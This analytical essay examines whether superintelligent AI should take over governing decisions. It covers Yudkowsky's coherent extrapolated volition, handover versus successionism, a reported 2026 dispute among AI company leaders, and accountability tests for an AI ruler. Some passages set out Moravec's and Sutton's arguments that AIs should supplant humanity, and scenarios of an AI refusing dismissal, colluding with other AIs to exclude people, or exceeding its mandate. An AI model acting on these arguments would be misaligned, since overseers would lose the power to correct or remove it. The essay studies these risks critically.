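Attempts to slow AI down assume that people will go on making the important decisions, but some writers have asked whether a superintelligence should make them instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He thought choosing the goal was only moderately difficult, and that it was much harder to build a machine that would keep to a goal without wiping out humanity. By November 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing in public about a handover, meaning the transfer of governing decisions from people to AI systems in order to serve human interests.

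### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A machine that gave Fred box A would do what he asked but would not get him the diamond.

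To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky imagines four changes:

- People know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the killing.
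- They have grown up together for longer, because people form many of their wishes by living and talking with others.

The AI would then act only where people's considered wishes cohere, meaning that many of them strongly agree and few strongly conflict with the ones that do.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a lake where mosquitoes breed. Ana and Ben want to spray it, and Carla does not. None of them knows that the spray would get into their drinking water and damage their children's kidneys. If they knew, all three would firmly oppose spraying. Their considered wishes cohere, so the AI would prevent the spraying, even though they would vote for it today by two to one.

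They also disagree about the meadow. Ana wants a chapel on it because her parents are buried there, Ben wants a football pitch, and Carla wants to leave it wild. Suppose none of them would change their mind however much they learned or talked. Their considered wishes would then conflict, so the AI would have no shared wish to act on.

Coherence depends on how strong and settled the wishes are, as well as how many people share them. If Ana came to favour the football pitch, but neither she nor Ben cared much about it, Carla's strong opposition could outweigh them both. In Yudkowsky's own example, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%.

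He gives no formula for this, but he wants the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. The AI should be especially slow to act on wishes that people today could not understand. For example, if our wiser selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should perhaps stop us from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill our lives with them. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to work out, it should ask a programmer or shut down.

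### Whose wishes count, and who combines them

In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, only people alive now have a say. Future generations, animals and digital minds matter to the extent that living people care about them. The defence is that a small group who care a great deal may be enough to protect them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else they wanted, so a minority of animal-rights activists should be able to prevent it. That protection would last only as long as somebody felt strongly about animals.

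A sceptic might also say that whoever writes the rule for combining wishes has already decided the outcome. Arbital answers by asking what the "least jerky" alternative would be. Programmers who consulted only their friends would treat everyone else worse, and so would programmers who gave everybody a volcano lair because they liked volcano lairs. People can also agree on a method before they know its results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron may still agree on an experiment to settle it. Alice may expect her considered wishes to differ from Bob's, but she has no good argument for why everyone else should put hers first.

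This is a strong argument for counting everybody, but it does not settle how to weigh their wishes, and a rule that looks fair can go badly wrong. One possible rule is Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates bargain and, in its original form, a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what would happen if 1% of people sincerely wanted to torment everyone else. Suppose an ordinary person values a kind dictator's rule at 1 and a cruel dictator's rule at −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to that person. Ordinary people would accept a deal worth 0 to avoid the lottery, so the cruel 1% could demand everything in return for not tormenting anyone. Yudkowsky's rule that blocking should be easier than acting would protect people better, since nearly everyone would strongly object to being tormented, but someone has to notice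 such a flaw before switching the machine on.

### When considered wishes still conflict

Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. It would stop anything from killing everyone, but would not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. That works for pizza because each person can have a different one, but Ana, Ben and Carla have only one meadow. If the AI leaves the meadow alone, it stays wild, so Carla gets what she wanted and the other two get nothing.

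Yudkowsky wrote that where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave options open and wait. Extrapolation might reduce the number of political disputes, since many rest on factual mistakes, but people would still have to settle the rest by bargaining or voting. Arbital suggests that if no juice pleases two people, they can toss a coin to decide which of them gets a juice they like, as long as the other doesn't mind it. People might be less willing to accept a coin toss over something more serious, such as their parents' graves.

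### Whether the procedure is technocratic

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) considers the hope of a world ruled by friendly superintelligence an extreme form of technocracy, or rule by technical experts. He criticizes researchers for treating the danger as a technical problem of matching an AI's goals to its programmer's, without questioning the economic system.

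Pueyo's thought experiment supposes that engineers have solved that technical problem. AI-run companies then compete with almost no political limits, and those that keep the most earnings grow fastest. They hold wages down to what people need to survive and work, and eventually stop paying dividends, so even the rich lose. Competition between the companies produces this outcome without any programmer having to choose it. Pueyo assumes very weak governments, but his example exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's plan. A company that set out to serve everyone's considered wishes would first have to survive among rivals that pursued only their own growth.

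Nobody could independently check what eight billion people would want after years of learning and reflection. Defenders could say that the engineers would supply only the method and everybody would supply the values, as in a census, but anyone who doubts a census can arrange a recount. If the engineers checked the results themselves and changed the procedure until they liked the outcome, they would gain the power that the proposal was meant to deny them. Without any check, a mistake could become permanent policy. Arbital concedes that checking the results may bring back the temptation to take control.

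### Why extrapolated wishes may authorise nobody

Hypothetical consent works best for people who cannot be asked, such as the surgeon's unconscious patient. But the AI can ask Ana, Ben and Carla. If it tells them about the drinking water, they can withdraw their support for the spraying, and the AI then has their actual agreement not to spray. It needs hypothetical consent only if they still want to spray after hearing the explanation, which is also when relying on such consent is hardest to justify.

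Yudkowsky saw a danger in human beings claiming to know what someone else really wants. If a hypothetical person, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky took this view because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions. In his view, a genie that warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer.

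Yudkowsky is right that a machine which could predict people accurately would remove one reason for distrust, but others would remain. A surgeon who knew for certain that a patient would later be glad of an operation would still need the patient's permission if he was conscious and refusing. Yudkowsky's preference for blocking over acting reduces the problem, because stopping someone from poisoning a lake interferes with him less than rearranging his life would. The AI may also be entitled to protect the children, who never agreed to the spraying. But that argument rests on the harm to the children, and would be just as good if their parents were never going to change their minds.

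### Yudkowsky's later view

The later restatement presents extrapolated volition as an ideal for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal. It recommends that builders not try this with the first superintelligence, and instead start with a limited system that performs a relatively simple task to remove the immediate danger. Beforehand, they can usefully agree that a later AI will serve everyone, so that none of them has to fear another's plans for it.

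Yudkowsky went further in a signed note of 2023. He accepted Cederborg's objection to the dictator lottery and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see that flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal. He added that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" in any case. "Baseline" humans are people without enhancement, which includes everyone alive today.

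### Handover and succession

In his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes two ideas that critics often conflate. He uses "successionism" for the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or override human interests. "Handoverism" is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

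Some researchers support successionism. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a world in which humanity's artificial offspring had displaced it. He compared people to ageing parents who fade away while their children seek their own fortunes. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for their successors instead of resisting them, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

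The comparison with parents makes succession sound gentler than it might be. Parents expect to die before their children because they are older, and few would agree to be pushed aside sooner because their children were cleverer. Sutton's question is more persuasive, because keeping a future AI as a servant might be a serious wrong if it could suffer or had plans of its own. But that is a reason to treat such an AI as an equal, or to avoid building it as a servant. It doesn't give the AI a right to rule, even if the AI is more intelligent than people.

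Alexander's case for a handover starts from a view of the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, we would automate the job, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators. The argument works for many things that states do, such as street cleaning, where residents can agree on what a good result looks like. It is weaker for legislators, whom residents elect largely because they disagree about what the state should provide and who should pay.

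He ranks five possible forms of handover from weakest to strongest. The first three are:

1. **Kemalist AI.** Would-be tyrants need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. Once AI has replaced both, whoever commands the military AIs could seize power. Alexander would therefore make those AIs loyal to democracy itself, and not to any person or group.
2. **President Claude.** A constitutional amendment would let an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a candidate that cannot lie, wants only to serve people and holds policies closer to the voter's own than any rival's, and asks why the voter would refuse.
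3. **Parliament of Angels.** Each citizen would train an AI representative on their political views. It would negotiate with all the others and vote as the citizen would with more knowledge and thousands of hours to spare. The citizen could override it.

The argument for Kemalist AI, in which military AIs are loyal to an ideal, is hard to dismiss. If the president alone commanded the AIs, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If the speaker of the House and the heads of the armed forces also had to approve each order, they could still stage a coup together and share power. Alexander considers requiring a majority of voters to approve every order, but thinks it unlikely that anyone would adopt such a system. The danger of Kemalist AI is that soldiers loyal to an ideal have to judge for themselves when a government has betrayed it. The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the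 guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk had founded, and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

The Parliament of Angels comes close to Yudkowsky's proposal, since each representative acts on an extrapolated wish. A citizen's right to override her representative is a great improvement, because she can act on her objections. But it protects her only to the extent that she can check what the representative does. If it cast 2,000 votes a year and she had time to study 20, she would be relying on it for the other 99%.

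### The dispute of November 2026

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Common Dreams, he was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang expected future models to automate AI research and warned that people could lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted technology to give everyone more agency, and thought the whole industry would have to act differently to achieve this.

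The statistician Will Fithian agreed with most of this but pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian proposed halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China. In his warning, Wang is clear about what he opposes but says very little about what Meta would do.

Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The argument is that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Dean Ball of OpenAI told her that the expectation of a handover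 was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good. His colleague Sam Altman had attacked the idea earlier that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in return for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

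Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and shows the phrase in brackets within a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The phrase might have been a proposal or a joke, so it is weak evidence of a plan, though Kaplan could easily clarify which it was.

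Dario Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to surrender their free will to AI. In his full statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied to rule by AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

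Amodei separated governance from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and had mixed views on automating those tasks. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The distinction explains some of the remarks that Axios held against Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which is compatible with keeping elections. The distinction fits less well with a 2024 essay in which he imagined AI systems distributing resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Deciding how to distribute resources is a form of governing, as Hughes also held. But Amodei offered this as one possible future economy and said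 the AI might derive its judgements from human values. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises him, writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

Delegating one task after another could still lead to a handover that nobody chose. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and observes that organisations have succeeded by devoting more and more of themselves to developing AI, whatever their original goals. Obsolete accepts that people might sensibly let machines decide where the machines do better by everyone's standards, but objects to a tiny group of technologists making that choice permanently for everyone, which is different from a patient choosing a robot surgeon.

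Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have any alternative. Apart from not building superintelligence at all, he considers every other plan he knows of either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has tried to describe an alternative, in which people use trusted AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of any that misbehave. Barak says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. The pacing proposals of 2026 were attempts to fill this gap.

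### Holding a superintelligence to account

Rost, whose point about comparable minds applies to all of these plans, makes rule by AI as easy to defend as he can. He imagines a superintelligence with authority over one area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and must regularly renew its mandate. He also assumes that the AI honestly tries to do its job.

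Even then, he finds problems in meeting all six of his requirements. Better technology might make the AI accountable and correctable. Better institutions might limit its scope and prevent a disaster if it fails. He sees no solution in existing theory for the remaining two: that citizens can judge the reasons for the AI's decisions, and that the AI does not dominate them.

People can hold experts to account even when the experts' reasoning is obscure. A parliament, for example, can question a central bank's governors, watch inflation and refuse to reappoint them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work for themselves. Members of parliament who could not follow a superintelligence's answers would also be unable to tell whether it should be replaced.

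Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges could still make their own decisions. Disclosure or better research tools might reveal hidden reasoning like this, but they would not help if the reasoning was beyond any human mind.

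He thinks that an AI restricted to reasons people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing. This is overstated, because many answers are much easier to check than to find. A mathematician may spend years looking for the factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. Similarly, an AI might discover a water treaty that no diplomat would have thought of, and eight governments could read it and see that each was better off. Some decisions can't be checked this way. If the AI told the same governments to close a harmless-looking laboratory because of a danger it could not explain, they could only trust it or refuse.

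### Whether better results could make up for this

Rule by AI is most likely to count as legitimate under Raz's standard, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it. Rost agrees and calls the argument from results the strongest case for an AI ruler. Citizens would only have to check its record, without needing to understand its reasons.

People could sometimes judge a superintelligence's decisions by their results, without knowing how it achieved them. Suppose that two similar provinces each have 900 deaths a year per 100,000 people, and an AI takes over the health service in one of them. After five years, the rate has fallen by 200 to 700 in that province and by 20 to 880 in the other, so the AI is probably preventing about 180 deaths a year per 100,000 people. For this comparison to be reliable, people would have to count the deaths independently of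 the AI.

The comparison fails where there is no second province. If the AI governed relations between nuclear powers and no war broke out, people could not tell whether it had prevented one. The AI might also shape the figures people used to judge it. Rost adds that people might lack the abilities they need to tell whether a measure captures what they value. For example, a low death rate would look good even if the AI had achieved it by keeping everyone indoors. His worry is less convincing in this case, because the people indoors would know that something was wrong. It is more serious for slow changes that people might never notice in themselves, such as a loss of interest in politics.

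Good results can justify giving an AI a narrow mandate with visible outcomes, as Rost himself suggests. They give much less support for granting it general powers. Estlund would add that even a perfect record does not explain why an expert should have authority over others.

### The other standards of legitimacy

No ruler can obtain the actual consent of a whole country, and neither could an AI. Individuals can consent to a representative in the Parliament of Angels, but they cannot stop other people's representatives from outvoting theirs. Hypothetical consent does not solve this problem, for the same reasons that apply to Yudkowsky's plan.

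A fair vote is more promising. If President Claude won an honest election, its authority would begin as any other president's does. But elections authorise people for a limited time, and those who lose accept the result partly because they will get another chance. A majority that installed an AI for ever would be using its equal say to deprive later generations of theirs. Alexander's example leaves future elections in place, so it avoids this problem as long as voters can really remove the winner.

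Rawls's standard requires reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Decisions the AI finds and people can then check could meet it, as could a limited appointment whose purpose everyone understands, but an unexplained order could not. Citizens might reasonably agree in advance to obey such orders in an emergency, as passengers obey a crew during an evacuation, but passengers can hold an inquiry afterwards.

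The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a further standard, under which people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. For example, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. By this test a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people because they could not stop it. Rost thinks ordinary reform could not fix this, since the problem comes from a gap in ability that new committees would not close. His tests may not persuade a reader who cares only about welfare, and he admits that they come from democratic and republican theory. He replies that they give varied results for courts, banks and the European Union, so he has not designed them to fail every institution.

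### Whether people could take power back

A right to dismiss the AI is useful only if the AI would comply. Rost considers three ways to ensure this. The AI might want to accept correction, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Its design might make resistance impossible, but no one has demonstrated such a design for a machine that powerful. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligence people wanted to appoint. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI would conclude on its own that it governed better when people trusted it and could remove it.

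Rome offers a hopeful precedent in Cincinnatus, whom the Senate made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He finished the job in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed for six months. But he lived among people who expected him to leave and could punish him if he didn't. Combining Alexander's proposals would weaken that safeguard. AIs loyal to democracy might remove a human president who refused to leave, but if President Claude refused, people would be asking one AI to remove another, perhaps a copy of itself. Rost suggests having several superintelligences with different goals check each other, which might help unless they reached an agreement that excluded people.

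Even if the AI obeyed every rule, legislators could gradually lose power by giving it another area to control each time it outperformed them, as happens in Lazar and Pascal's imaginary town. In a pandemic, the AI might exceed its mandate, and a grateful public might approve afterwards. Because problems in one area usually affect other areas, it could also argue honestly that it needed to manage transport in order to manage health.

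A formal right to object may not stop this. European Union law allows national parliaments to complain that a proposed law should be made at a lower level of government. In 2012, twelve parliaments complained about a proposal, enough to meet the legal threshold for the first time. The Commission could legally have gone ahead anyway. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

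People would also need to remember how to govern. After thirty years of automated administration, there might be no officials left who had balanced a budget or run a hospital. A country could guard against this by suspending its AI for two weeks every year and letting people do the work. The exercise would be expensive, and some patients might die as a result. Voters would also learn from it whether they could still dismiss the AI. If too many people would die in two weeks without the AI for the country to consider suspending it, voters could still decide every few years whether to renew its mandate, but they would have little choice except to renew it.
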